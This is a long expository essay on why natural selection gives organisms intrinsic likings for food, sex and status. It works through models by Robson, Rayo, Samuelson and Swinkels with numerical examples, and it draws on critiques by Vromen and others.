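# Why evolution makes organisms want food, sex and status for their own sake when they do not know what raises fitness

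## What needs explaining when organisms want food, sex and status for their own sake?

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when their carriers leave more surviving descendants than others do. Food, sex and social status matter to this process only through their effect on reproduction. An animal that eats well but neither breeds nor helps its kin breed does not pass on its appetite. Yet animals, including people, do not appear to pursue these things as a means of having descendants. A hungry person enjoys bread without thinking about reproduction, and couples use contraception to have sex without conceiving.

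Korb and Brumley (2015) note in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* that Jared Diamond used the question in their subtitle as the title of a popular book. They say he took it to be rhetorical, since creatures that found no pleasure in sex died out. That explains why organisms seek sex and food, but not why they want them for their own sake. A creature that cared only about having descendants would seek them too, if it understood that starving and celibate creatures have none.

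Most economists take human preferences as given, but a small group treats them as products of natural selection. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people get utility from anything other than successful descendants, when evolutionary success depends on nothing else. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, similarly ask, "why have we been made to care about anything other than offspring?" On the face of it, a rational creature would value food only as a means to leaving descendants. These economists answer that organisms do not know enough about what leads to descendants, and that inherited likings make up for the missing knowledge.

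### Fitness, utility and belief

Fitness here means expected reproductive success, counted in surviving offspring or descendants. If half the organisms with a foraging habit have three surviving young and the other half have one, the habit's fitness is two.

Taking the average in this way assumes that each individual's luck is independent of the others'. Jonathan Birch, reviewing Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), describes a case, originally Robson's, in which it is not. One type of organism has nine offspring each in good years and one each in bad years, with a single coin toss deciding the outcome for all of them. Another type has eight or one, with a separate toss for each individual. The first type has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, but its long-run growth factor is the geometric mean, √(9 × 1) = 3, so the second type takes over. The models of built-in likings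 leave out shared risk and use expected offspring. They also count only the individual's own offspring, where many biologists would include effects on relatives, and Korb and Brumley object to this. The objection is fair, but it changes only what the final good is. Food is still a means to that good, so we still have to explain why organisms want it for its own sake.

A utility function is a ranking, with strengths, of outcomes and actions, which an agent acts to maximise in expectation. A forager might attach 10 to a meal of ripe fruit, 4 to a meal of roots, 0 to going hungry and −50 to meeting a leopard. To compare actions she weights each outcome by its probability. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

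EU(*a*) = Σ U(*oᵢ*) P(*oᵢ* | *a*),

where the *oᵢ* are the possible outcomes. Suppose the walk to the fruit tree brings fruit with probability 0.7, a leopard with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing. Its expected utility is 7 − 1 = 6, and she goes, because roots near the camp are worth only 4. If the chance of a leopard rises to 0.08, with the chance of fruit unchanged, the figure falls to 3 and she digs roots. Her likings have stayed the same throughout; only her beliefs have moved.

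Those beliefs combine a prior belief with a signal. A prior belief is what the agent thinks is likely before she has any evidence about the case at hand, such as how often an unfamiliar kind of berry is poisonous. A signal is an observation that is correlated with the truth but doesn't settle it, such as a bitter taste. Suppose one kind of berry in five is poisonous, and 80% of the poisonous kinds taste bitter but only 20% of the safe ones do. A forager who knows all this and tastes bitterness should put the chance of poison at 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16), or one half. If she wrongly starts from a prior of one in fifty, the same taste raises her estimate only to about 8%, even though she tastes and calculates correctly.

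Food and sex are intermediate goods, which matter to selection only because they lead to reproduction. Status is the least settled case. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) thought a biological origin for the concern with status very plausible, but judged that nobody had yet treated it definitively.

### Means and ends

People want many things as means to something else, and these wants are easy to explain. Money is the clearest example. When people learn that no shop or bank will accept a withdrawn banknote, they stop wanting more of those notes. But someone who knows that a drink contains no sugar, and so no energy, may still enjoy its sweetness. Wanting something for itself, whatever one believes about its consequences, is called intrinsic valuation.

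Rayo and Robson draw the same line between "primary" and "secondary" arguments of utility, where an "argument" is a variable in the utility function. They cite a list of primary arguments that includes food, prestige, temperature, a view and sex. It is not always easy to tell from outside which kind a want is. Jeremy Bentham put wealth among his simple pleasures but defended the choice by what wealth can buy, and Rayo and Robson remark that money is so familiar a means that people respond to it almost automatically. The test is whether the want survives a change in belief about what its object leads to.

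Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition, the period in which incomes rose and birth rates fell, as *prima facie* evidence that people do not want food and comfort only as a means to having offspring. People who could have afforded more children had fewer, and consumed more of other things. *Prima facie* seems the right description, since parents might have been having fewer children to improve each child's prospects. Still, the transition is hard to explain if people want goods only for the descendants those goods will bring.

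### Evolution as a designer

Economists borrow a model from the theory of the firm to work out which likings selection would produce. An owner (the principal) wants profit and hires a manager (the agent) who knows far more about the daily business. The owner cannot dictate every decision, so she writes a contract that rewards the manager for deciding well. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, put evolution in the owner's place and the individual organism in the manager's. The individual can see where the food is this week, while ancestral experience over many generations bears on what food does for survival. The theorist then asks which utility function a designer who cared only about fitness would give the individual.

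Rayo and Robson note two flaws in the comparison. An employer cannot change what a manager enjoys, but changing what the agent enjoys is all this designer does. The designer also cannot pass its information directly to the agent, even though the two have no conflict of interest over it.

The designer is shorthand for selection among heritable variants and doesn't imply intention. Samuelson and Swinkels illustrate this selection with carrots. Some individuals like carrots slightly more than others do. Those with the best diet leave more offspring, who inherit their taste. After enough generations, the typical strength of liking is close to the one that yields the most offspring, and no individual needs to know what carrots do for the body for this to happen.

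The shorthand can still mislead. Birch reports Okasha's view that natural selection is neither an agent nor goal-directed, and that it reliably maximises a quantity only under restrictive assumptions. Birch does find it reasonable to treat organisms as agents, because their flexible behaviour gives them something like real choices. Samuelson and Swinkels make such restrictive assumptions openly. In their model, the success of a taste does not depend on how many others share it, and fitness rises to a single peak that small mutations can climb. These assumptions seem harmless enough for a taste in food, but they fit status less well, because what an animal gains by striving for rank depends on how hard its rivals are striving.

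Part of the idea appears in William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which gives the usual definition of instinct as acting so as to produce certain ends without foresight of them. Robson credits the principal-agent metaphor to Kenneth Binmore's work of 1994. Samuelson and Swinkels had a first draft of their paper in September 2000. In 2001 Robson published both his survey and a formal model, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, in which a utility function lets individuals adapt quickly to gambles whose odds they do not know. The subject now has a textbook, Robson and Samuelson's *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (2026).

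This kind of work always risks explaining too much. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, warned that one can explain any behaviour by adding a taste for it to the utility function, and that claiming there is a good evolutionary reason for a taste has to add something to claiming that the taste exists. The theory needs a case in which it predicts no taste.

### The agent who knows everything relevant

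One such case is an agent who understands the causal and statistical structure of her world. She knows how food turns into health and health into surviving children, how often each danger strikes, and how far to trust each sign of it. For sex alone, Samuelson and Swinkels observe, her knowledge would include that a random encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and how that figure varies with the partner's age and health. She may still be unsure whether a leopard is near, as long as the probability she assigns to it fits the evidence she has.

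For this agent, the best utility function counts only descendants. Write F(*a*) for the expected number of descendants from action *a*, given everything she has observed. With this utility function she picks the action *a*\* with the highest F, which is the best she can do with that information. Now suppose she also likes some actions for their own sake, so that she maximises F(*a*) + L(*a*), where L(*a*) is her liking for action *a*. The liking cannot raise her expected number of descendants, because she either still picks *a*\* or switches to an action whose F is no higher, and generally lower.

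Suppose that at dusk a forager can expect 2.00 descendants if she goes home and 1.97 if she stays to finish a carcass, because there are hyenas nearby. If she values only descendants, she goes home. If she also likes meat for its own sake, and gives that liking the same weight as 0.05 of a descendant, she stays (2.02 against 2.00), which lowers her expected descendants by 0.03. On a safer evening, when staying to eat would add 0.10 descendants, she stays with or without the liking. Her expected number of descendants, F, already takes into account what she knows about the value of meat, so the liking counts part of that value twice.

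Rayo and Robson get the same result in their own setting. If the individual has all the information that the designer has, a utility function equal to fitness aligns their aims exactly, and separate tastes serve no purpose. The theory therefore rules out strong intrinsic likings in creatures that fully understand how their choices affect fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from the many intrinsic likings people have that people process information imperfectly.

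That inference is good but not conclusive. First, she switches to *b* only if L(*b*) − L(*a*\*) is at least as large as the fitness she gives up, so a faint liking can lower her fitness only a little, and selection against it will be weak. Some minor tastes may persist because they do little harm. Second, Robson holds that utility arose before any high degree of intelligence, in brain structures much older than the frontal lobes. Our appetites may therefore be left over from a time when no animal could have acted on a wish for descendants. But an appetite that reduces the number of offspring ought to fade once the animals that have it understand enough to do without it. Hunger and lust are not faint and do not seem to be fading, which suggests that the understanding never became good enough.

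### Three ways of not knowing

An agent can fall short of the benchmark in several ways, and the models differ in which one they take up.

An organism may have too little experience to learn what raises its fitness. A mother who compared two diets by counting the children she raised on each would have only a few children to count. Robson bases his argument for intermediate goods on this small-sample problem.

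A forager may have plenty of signals and still misread them. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that herds changed their routes quickly in the ancestral environment, so a couple of years without game at the old place was good evidence about the next year. But famine could follow a long run of plenty, so a few good years were little evidence that the next would be good too. She should therefore revise her beliefs quickly about herds and slowly about famine. In their model she cannot, because she must apply a single belief rule to everything. A belief rule is a fixed way of turning signals into estimated chances of success. Samuelson lists limits on computation as a separate difficulty, but they have much the same effect in practice, since she has the facts and still draws the wrong conclusion.

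A person may also reason perfectly but never observe a fact that affects her fitness. Exposure to ultraviolet light helps the body make vitamin D, but nobody is born knowing this. Rayo and Robson note that the compatibility of two partners' immune systems affects their children's health, but people can't inspect a partner's immune system. They cite evidence that mates with compatible immune systems smell good, so a person who follows that smell can choose a compatible mate without knowing about the compatibility.

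These failings need different remedies. Many more children would help the woman comparing diets, but they would do little for an agent with a fixed belief rule, who repeats her error however much evidence she gets. A liking can offset that error where it does the most damage, though Samuelson and Swinkels' agent still makes some mistakes. In Rayo and Robson's model, the individual reasons correctly but lacks a fact. Under their assumptions, a suitable utility function leads her to the choice she would have made had she known it.

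## Why can't organisms learn or inherit the knowledge of what raises fitness?

A forager would not need a liking for food if she could learn for herself which foods lead to surviving children, if she were born knowing this, or if she followed fixed routines and had no wants at all. The case for built-in likings depends on these alternatives being worse, and some of the arguments against them are much stronger than others.

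### Counting one's own children

Robson argues that organisms can't easily learn what raises fitness from their own offspring because they have so few. Robson and Robalino point out that in a population of constant size, each couple has two offspring on average. A cod lays millions of eggs but can't learn from them any more easily, since typically only a couple become breeding adults and the parent isn't there to see which.

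Robson and Robalino give a simple example. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, an average of 5/3. Option B reverses these odds and averages 4/3. An individual who doesn't know which is better tries each once and commits to whichever yielded more, choosing at random if they tie. A yields more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, B yields more with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and they tie with probability 4/9. She therefore settles on A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and on B with probability 1/3. She then expects (2/3)(5/3) + (1/3)(4/3) = 14/9 offspring, or about 1.56, each time she reproduces. Someone born preferring A expects 5/3, or about 1.67.

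This small difference compounds. If these are the averages per generation, the ratio of experimenters to A-lovers is multiplied by 14/15 every generation, so it halves in about ten. A line born preferring B does worse than either, at 4/3. An inborn preference can be wrong, but the lines that have the wrong one die out, and the survivors' preference reflects how thousands of ancestors fared instead of one individual's luck.

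More trials help, but slowly. Say that a trial points to A if A yields two offspring or B yields only one. Every trial then points to A with probability 2/3, whichever option she is trying. If K is the number of trials that point to A after *n* trials of each option, her chance of error is

P(K < *n*) + ½ P(K = *n*), where K is binomial with 2*n* trials and probability 2/3.

With three trials of each, the chance of error is (73 + 80)/729, or about 0.21. To get it below 5%, she needs twelve trials of each, during which she would have 36 offspring on average. Most diets probably differ by less than A and B do. If the chances of two offspring were 0.55 and 0.45, she would need around 130 trials of each.

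She could also watch her neighbours. Two dozen mothers who compared notes would have those twelve trials of each between them. These models leave out such shared learning, which is a real gap when they are applied to people. But the mothers would have to remember who ate what, and wait years to see how the children turned out. Samuelson and Swinkels emphasise this delay. They argue that nobody can learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births in time to use the knowledge, and that nobody lives long enough to learn that famine can follow generations of plenty.

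An inborn preference can be wrong if circumstances have changed. Suppose that B is the better option for some fraction *s* of individuals, independently of one another. The A-lover's average then falls to 5/3 − *s*/3, while a learner who errs with probability *e* averages 5/3 − *e*/3. The inborn preference therefore does better as long as it is wrong less often than the learner (*s* < *e*). Compared with a learner who has tried each option only once, it does better even if it is wrong in almost a third of lifetimes. A preference for fat or protein easily meets this standard because the body's need for them hardly changes, but a preference for a particular fishing spot would not.

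### Likings for foods, knowledge of places

Robson and Robalino's foraging model splits the problem along this line. An individual chooses which foods to look for and where to look for each. She searches so often that luck evens out. If she spends a share πᵢ of her time on food *i*, at a place where the chance of finding a unit of it is *pᵢ*, she gets it at the steady rate πᵢ*pᵢ*. Offspring then arrive at the rate

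λ(π₁*p*₁, π₂*p*₂, …),

where λ rises with the supply of each food.

If the chances of finding each food stayed the same for long enough, selection could determine almost everything she does, including how long she looks for each food and where. Robson and Robalino find this implausible because local chances change too quickly for selection to act on them. In their solution, she inherits λ as her utility function and observes the chances for herself. She likes meat and roots, and likes them best together, without needing to know that λ has anything to do with children.

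Suppose that a forager has λ = √*m* + √*r* offspring a year, where *m* and *r* are the rates at which she gets meat and roots. The square roots make a mixed diet better than a large amount of one food. This year the best chance of roots is 0.6, by the river, and the best chance of meat is 0.2, on the hill. She does best to spend three quarters of her time on roots and the rest hunting, which gives √0.45 + √0.05, or about 0.89. Next year the herds come down to the river, and the chance of meat becomes 0.6 there and 0.1 on the hill. With the same likings, she now hunts by the river and divides her time equally between meat and roots, which gives √0.3 + √0.3, or about 1.10. A forager who had inherited last year's routine would still spend a quarter of her time hunting on the hill, and would get only √0.45 + √0.025, or about 0.83.

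This forager already knows the odds, but the individual in Robson's 2001 bandit model has to learn them. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers whose odds the player doesn't know. In the model, each pull yields an amount of food, and each amount of food brings offspring at a certain rate. Robson shows that if the animal's utility function matches that rate, a simple rule of thumb that uses no beliefs about probabilities maximizes expected offspring when there are many pulls. He also shows that any rule that does this well whatever the odds must behave as if it contained that utility function.

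Learning from meals is better than counting children largely because it is faster. Suppose one place yields a good meal on two days in three and another on one day in three. As with options A and B, she needs twelve trials of each to get her chance of error below 5%. But each trial now takes a day, so she finishes in 24 days.

For this to work, her utility has to track offspring, not just the amount of food. Suppose one patch gives four units every day, while another gives nothing or nine units with equal chances, an average of 4.5. If offspring rise with the square root of the day's food, the steady patch is worth 2 and the variable one 1.5. An animal that only counted units of food would choose the variable patch and leave fewer offspring. So she has to inherit a liking for food that reflects how much each further portion adds to her offspring.

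Animals do seem capable of this sort of learning. Robson cites a 1978 experiment by John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor, in which great tits chose between two options that gave rewards with unknown probabilities. The birds gave up some reward early on to learn more about the options, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum.

### Inheriting the facts

Rayo and Robson dismiss as unrealistic the idea that selection could instead have produced animals born knowing how food affects their fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels give a fuller reason, based on how much correct information mutation would have to produce.

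A taste for carrots can vary along one dimension, so selection can adjust it without the animal knowing what carrots do. For the animal to know this, its brain would have to contain the idea of vitamin A, the vitamin's effects on various parts of the body, and how each effect bears on survival and reproduction. Random mutation would have to find this arrangement in a space with vastly more dimensions. A slightly stronger taste for carrots can also raise fitness at once, whereas partial knowledge may not. If the full explanation has five steps, an animal that has inherited four of them may behave no better than one that has inherited none, so selection has nothing to favour until the fifth appears.

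Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that moths fly towards light for a similar reason. A moth presumably cannot work out the benefits of meeting other moths, but an urge to fly towards light can bring it to them.

They also compare nutrition with grammar. Following Steven Pinker, they hold that people are born with some basic knowledge of grammar, and estimate that a fairly complete description of it would fill a couple of dozen pages. A summary of what scientists know about nutrition would fill thousands, and would probably still guide people less well than their tastes do. But if they are right about grammar, brains can inherit some knowledge, so their argument has to be that inheriting much more would be too great a burden. That is a reasonable argument, because human brains already use an unusual amount of energy, babies' large heads make birth dangerous for their mothers, and children take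 a long time to mature.

An animal could still inherit the simpler belief that eating carrots leads to more surviving young, without any knowledge of vitamin A. Such a belief could vary in strength, as a taste can, so mutation should be able to adjust it in much the same way. Combined with a wish for descendants, the belief would lead the animal to eat carrots.

The belief that carrots are good for children would have to be hard to change, however. A mother who dropped it after raising two healthy children without carrots would again be drawing a conclusion from too small a sample. Yet she should give up other beliefs quickly, so she would need a separate rule for revising beliefs on each subject, which Samuelson and Swinkels' model rules out. A belief that no experience could change would also be hard to distinguish from a liking, and it would be useful only to an animal that had some idea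 of descendants. Korb and Brumley suggest that feelings evolved before prediction, because an animal can act on a feeling without memory or learning. They admit that this is speculation, but if they are right, animals that could not have held the belief already had likings. The case against inherited knowledge seems stronger for those animals than for humans, who can at least have the thought that a food is good for their children.

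### Routines without wants

An animal that inherited what to do would need neither wants nor knowledge of what raises fitness. In *Evolution and Human Nature*, Robson (2002) argues that preferences over consumption are inborn, while beliefs respond to local knowledge and choices stay flexible. He contrasts this with a creature whose choices are also inborn. A long enough list of inborn instructions could in principle cover every circumstance, but Rayo and Robson suspect that an animal that draws its own inferences would be more efficient.

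Robson had made a related argument in his 2001 survey, based on the resources a brain needs. Suppose an animal has to pick the better of any two bundles of goods, out of N possible bundles. Storing the right choice for every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 instructions, while storing a utility for each bundle takes only N numbers, plus some fixed machinery for comparing them. If each instruction and each utility uses one unit of resources and the machinery uses 100, then with ten bundles storing instructions uses less, at 45 units against 110. From sixteen bundles on, storing utilities uses less, and with fifty it uses 150 units against 1,225.

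In 2003 the philosopher of economics Jack Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticised this argument and much else in Robson's work. He sees no reason why inborn behaviour should work pair by pair. He also objects that Robson treats the ability to compare utilities as needing resources only once, when an animal uses energy on every comparison. Vromen thinks it far from obvious that utilities take fewer resources overall, once one counts those needed to encode a capacity in the genes, grow it and run it.

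The second objection seems right. The first is weaker than it looks, because the obvious alternative to a list of pairs is a single list of all the bundles from best to worst, which is already a preference ranking. Vromen would answer that such a ranking need not exist anywhere in the animal. Entirely inborn behaviour can be consistent enough for an economist to describe it with a utility function, so Robson's converse result, that successful behaviour must look as if it came from the right utility function, does not show how the animal produces that behaviour.

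One could accept this and still defend rational-agent models in economics as descriptions of what people choose, but that would not explain why they choose it, or why they want food for its own sake. The philosopher Kim Sterelny described this defence in *From fitness to utility* (2012). Its supporters take the models to capture stable dispositions to choose in important, familiar situations, not how the mind works. On this view, people may follow makeshift rules that happen to approximate rational choice where they have had practice. The defence is also not much use to Robson and Robalino, who hold that utility is brain activity that drives choice.

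Vromen mainly objects that Robson considers only two kinds of creature, the automaton and the flexible maximiser, and gives no evidence that they ever competed. He proposes a third kind, which relies on specialised mechanisms or simple rules. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby believe that the mind contains many modules, specialised mechanisms that each respond to their own kind of input. For instance, people often fail to infer that P is false when P implies Q and Q is false, but they do much better when the task is to catch someone cheating on a social agreement. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues instead describe fast and frugal heuristics, simple rules that need little information or computation. With such mechanisms, an animal can do X in conditions A and Y in conditions B without any general ability to weigh options.

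Rigid routines fail where local conditions vary, as the usual objection says, but one simple heuristic can recover most of the loss. The forager who kept climbing the hill lost about a quarter of the offspring she could have had. If she instead hunts wherever there is most game and keeps the rest of her routine, she still spends only a quarter of her time hunting, when half would be best, but she gets √0.45 + √0.15, or about 1.06, against a possible 1.10. If weighing up all the options would lower her total by more than that difference, she does better with the heuristic.

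Vromen concedes that heuristics are more likely to fail when an organism meets something unprecedented. He also grants that a general problem-solver might be worth having despite its drawbacks if there were enough novelty, though the theorists he draws on doubt that humans ever evolved one. Vromen traces part of the disagreement to the empirical question of how much novelty our ancestors faced. Robson assumes a lot of novelty in his models without showing that there was any.

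Heuristics may still need likings. In Robson's bandit model, the animal's rule of thumb is to try two levers in turn, keep a running total of the difference in utility, and commit to one lever once the total passes a set value. Vromen doubts that our distant ancestors could have kept such a total. He finds it more plausible that they stayed with an option if their last experience of it was satisfying enough and otherwise switched to the other. He points out that an animal following this rule may keep switching forever, so the right utility function no longer guarantees the best result.

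Still, the animal does better than it would by choosing at random. Suppose again that one place gives a satisfying meal on two days in three and the other on one day in three. The animal leaves the good place after a third of its visits and the poor place after two thirds, so in the long run it spends two thirds of its time at the good one. It eats well on five days in nine, compared with one in two if it chose at random and two in three if it knew which place was better. It needs no memory beyond the last meal and no beliefs about the odds, but it must find some meals more satisfying than others. Vromen himself remarks in a footnote that it is hard to see how nature could produce automatic responses to food except through likings and dislikings.

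## How can a built-in liking correct a wrong belief?

An agent who misjudges her chances of survival will sometimes turn down food she should eat. If she also enjoys eating for its own sake, she will turn it down less often, even though her beliefs are no more accurate. Samuelson and Swinkels use a model with one agent and one decision to work out how strong such a liking should be.

### One decision and two signals

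The agent meets an option, such as a chance to eat, and either accepts or rejects it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. She succeeds with probability *p* if she accepts and *q* if she rejects, and both probabilities vary between occasions. For example, a rival guarding the food lowers *p* by making it dangerous to eat, and a drought lowers *q* by making it dangerous to go without.

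She cannot observe *p* or *q* directly, but she gets a signal *s₁* about *p* and a signal *s₂* about *q*. A higher signal means a higher chance of success on average. Her belief rule φ always gives a higher estimate of success for a higher signal. She has to use φ for both signals, even if *s₁* is an excellent guide and *s₂* is worthless.

Success gives her a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. Accepting the option gives her a further utility *y*, the built-in liking, whether or not she succeeds. If *y* is zero, she values eating only for its effect on her survival, and if it is negative, she has an aversion to eating. A separate utility for rejecting would be redundant, because only the difference between the two utilities affects her choice. Samuelson and Swinkels also assume that φ does not depend on *y*, so she never treats her own appetite as evidence about the food.

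Her expected utility from accepting is φ(*s₁*)(1 + *y*) + (1 − φ(*s₁*))*y*, which simplifies to φ(*s₁*) + *y*. Her expected utility from rejecting is φ(*s₂*). Write δ for the estimated difference between the two chances of success, φ(*s₁*) − φ(*s₂*). She then follows a simple rule:

accept when *y* + δ > 0.

Suppose she thinks her chance of survival is 0.5 if she eats and 0.6 if she doesn't, so δ is −0.1. Without a liking for the food, she leaves it alone. A liking of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the value she places on eating, whatever she believes about survival. She therefore eats whenever she thinks eating lowers her chance of survival by less than 0.2, as she does here.

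### The best strength for a liking

The agent would do best to accept whenever the true difference, Δ = *p* − *q*, is positive, but she has only her estimate to go by. The best value of *y* brings her choices as close to that ideal as possible.

Suppose that mutation makes the liking slightly stronger. On most occasions this changes nothing, because she was going to accept anyway or still prefers to reject. Her choice changes only on occasions when she was just short of accepting, with δ very close to −*y*. If accepting is the better choice on average across these marginal cases, the stronger liking raises her chance of success and selection favours it. If rejecting is better on average, selection favours a weaker liking. The best liking is therefore the one for which

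E{Δ | δ = −*y*} = 0.

The left-hand side is the average true difference between accepting and rejecting, over all the occasions when the agent is exactly indifferent. By Samuelson and Swinkels' Proposition 1, the best liking makes her indifferent exactly where a perfectly informed reader of the same estimate would be. If eating and not eating are equally good on average when she thinks eating lowers her chance by 0.15, then the best liking is 0.15.

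The result assumes that the option is, on average, at least as good when she thinks more highly of it as when she thinks less highly of it. This assumption gives fitness a single peak as the liking changes.

Proposition 1 also implies that the best liking is zero when E{Δ | δ = 0} = 0, which means that when the agent thinks the two choices are equally good, they are equally good on average. This is true of an agent with accurate beliefs, and of one whose beliefs are badly wrong elsewhere but right on average in the marginal case. Suppose she thinks that eating raises her chance of survival by 0.4 when it really raises it by 0.1. She eats, as she would if she knew the truth, so there is no selection against the error.

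Korb and Brumley accept the result in general terms and call it Gap Theory, because the liking fills the gap between what the agent predicts and what is true. The name fits if one measures the gap at the point where the agent is indifferent. An agent who is too pessimistic about eating at that point needs a liking for food, and one who is too optimistic needs an aversion to it.

### A forager who misjudges the danger of going hungry

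Samuelson and Swinkels' second example illustrates this with numbers. The agent's chance of success from accepting, *p*, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and she observes it exactly. Her chance of success from rejecting, *q*, is always 1/3. She also receives a signal about *q*, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 and contains no information about *q*.

A forager might see very well how risky it is to get some food, but judge how safe it would be to go hungry by how many good seasons she remembers. In this example, her memories have no bearing on the danger of going hungry. Someone who understood this would ignore them and eat whenever *p* was above 1/3. The forager can't, because she takes the signal of the food's risk at face value and has to read her memories by the same rule, φ(*s*) = *s*.

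To find the best liking, take all the occasions on which her estimated difference δ has some value *t*. On these occasions *p* equals *s₂* + *t*. If *t* is negative, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 + *t*, and if *t* is positive, it is spread evenly between *t* and 1. Its average is (1 + *t*)/2 in both cases. Subtracting the true value of *q* gives

E{Δ | δ = *t*} = (1 + *t*)/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + *t*/2.

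This is 1/6 when *t* is 0, so when she thinks eating and going hungry are equally safe, eating is in fact safer by that much on average. The expression is zero when *t* = −1/3, so the best liking is *y* = 1/3.

How much good does this liking do her? For a given *p*, she accepts if *s₂* is below *p* + *y*, which happens with probability *p* + *y*, or with certainty if that sum is above 1. Averaging over all values of *p*, her chance of success for any liking from 0 to 1 is

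1/3 + ∫₀¹ min(1, *p* + *y*)(*p* − 1/3) d*p* = 1/2 + *y*(1 − *y*)²/6.

With no liking, she succeeds with probability 0.500. With the best liking, 1/3, she succeeds with probability 85/162, or about 0.525. Someone with full knowledge, who ate whenever *p* was above 1/3, would succeed with probability 5/9, or about 0.556. The best liking therefore closes four ninths of the gap between her and someone with full knowledge. A liking of only 0.1 would raise her probability to about 0.514, more than half of the gain from the best liking, so selection can favor even a slight liking for food and then strengthen it. If the liking rises to 1, she eats however great the danger, and her probability of success falls back to 0.500.

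The liking reduces one kind of mistake and increases another. Over 180 such occasions, a forager with no liking would on average refuse food 40 times when she should eat, and eat 10 times when she should refuse. With the best liking, she wrongly refuses only 10 times but wrongly eats 30 times, so her total mistakes fall from 50 to 40. Each of the 30 wrong refusals she avoids would have lowered her chance of success by about 0.26 on average, while each of the 20 extra times she wrongly eats lowers it by about 0.17.

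Rayo and Robson describe Samuelson and Swinkels' approach as emphasising "second-best solutions that lead to behavioral biases", and the forager illustrates this. She now makes the mistake of eating when the danger is too great three times as often as before. Someone watching her might well conclude that her appetite was too strong, but she would be less likely to survive with a weaker one.

### Why selection cannot just improve the belief rule

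As long as the forager has to use one belief rule for both signals, no improvement to that rule can help her unless she also has a liking. Selection therefore can't make the liking unnecessary by improving the rule, even if the rule is the source of her trouble.

Without a liking, she accepts the food when φ(*s₁*) is greater than φ(*s₂*). Since a higher signal always produces a higher estimate, she accepts exactly when *s₁* is greater than *s₂*. If her signals are 0.4 and 0.6, she refuses the food whether she takes them at face value or squares them to get more cautious estimates of 0.16 and 0.36. Every such rule leads to the same choices, so her chance of success without a liking is 0.500 under all of them.

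A better rule can help once she has a liking. Suppose she has a liking of 0.5 and treats signals below 1/3 as meaning almost no chance of success and signals above 1/3 as meaning near certainty. She then refuses only when eating looks bad and going hungry looks safe. Her one remaining mistake is to eat when both signals are low. She does this on one occasion in nine, and it lowers her chance of success on those occasions by 1/6 on average. Her overall chance of success is therefore about 0.537, up from the 0.525 she got by taking signals at face value. If she loses the liking but keeps the improved rule, her chance returns to 0.500.

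Samuelson and Swinkels say that under some belief rules the best liking in this example would be zero. This seems to concede too much, because a strong enough liking would do better. A liking so strong that she always eats gives her a 0.500 chance of success, the same as no liking. If the liking is very slightly weaker, she refuses only when her signal about eating is close to 0 and her signal about going hungry is close to 1. She is right to refuse then, because *p* is far below 1/3, so her chance of success rises above 0.500 whichever rule she uses. Under some rules a liking of zero does beat any slightly stronger or weaker one, so selection working through small mutations might get stuck there. But there is then more than one peak, and Samuelson and Swinkels assume only one.

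In some situations an agent can do without a liking even though her beliefs are poor. Samuelson and Swinkels' Corollary 1 gives a sufficient condition: for every signal value *t*,

E{*p* | *s₁* = *t*} = E{*q* | *s₂* = *t*}.

This means that a given signal has the same meaning whichever option it is about. For example, a forager might choose between two bushes with the same kind of berries, judging them by smell. If a stronger smell indicates better berries on both bushes, and to the same degree, she only has to pick the bush with the stronger smell. She may be far too optimistic about berries in general, but she is equally optimistic about both bushes, so she chooses correctly. Her optimism can mislead her when the alternative is to go without berries, because she judges that alternative by quite different signs.

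When the signals differ in meaning, a liking of zero can still be best, but only by coincidence. The gains from a slightly stronger liking on some occasions would have to exactly cancel the losses on others. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an arbitrarily small change in the environment can upset this balance. If an environment lacks the balance, a small enough change will not create it.

Their example shows that the coincidence holds only under narrow conditions. In it, the chance of surviving without food varies between kinds of situation, but everything else stays as before, including the forager's habit of taking signals at face value. Setting (1 + *t*)/2 equal to *q* gives a best liking of 1 − 2*q*.

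| Chance of success if she rejects (*q*) | Best liking (*y*) | Success with no liking | Success with the best liking | Success with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.433 | 0.505 | 0.520 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.820 |

She is best off without a liking only when *q* is 0.5. Her errors then happen to balance in the marginal case, so a liking or an aversion would do more harm than good. She still does worse than someone with full knowledge, because her signal about going hungry is useless. She needs a liking for the food when going hungry is more dangerous than it is at *q* = 0.5, and an aversion when it is safer.

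A different belief rule would only move the point of balance to another value of *q*. For any given rule, the average of *p* on the occasions when she sees a tie is a single number, so only one value of *q* can equal it. If she faces many kinds of situation, she will therefore need likings or aversions in nearly all of them. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels' examples, the agent does better with an aversion to one option even though her estimates of both are right on average.

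The table is based on the assumption that selection can give her a separate liking for each kind of situation. This is plausible when the situations involve foods that taste different, but much less plausible when they involve the same food and it is vital only in some of them.

### Do animals really have only one belief rule?

Everything so far depends on the agent having to read all signals by one rule. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that if she could have a separate rule for each signal, the solution would be trivial, because she would not need a liking. The forager, for instance, would take her first signal at face value and answer "one third" whatever the second one was.

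They admit that nobody literally uses one rule for everything. But they argue that an animal's ways of processing information must be few and crude compared with the variety of situations it meets, and that a single rule is a convenient way to represent this. This weaker claim is enough for the argument. If an animal has ten rules and meets a thousand kinds of signal, many signals will share a rule even though the animal should trust some of them more than others. A liking can then help with choices that depend on those signals.

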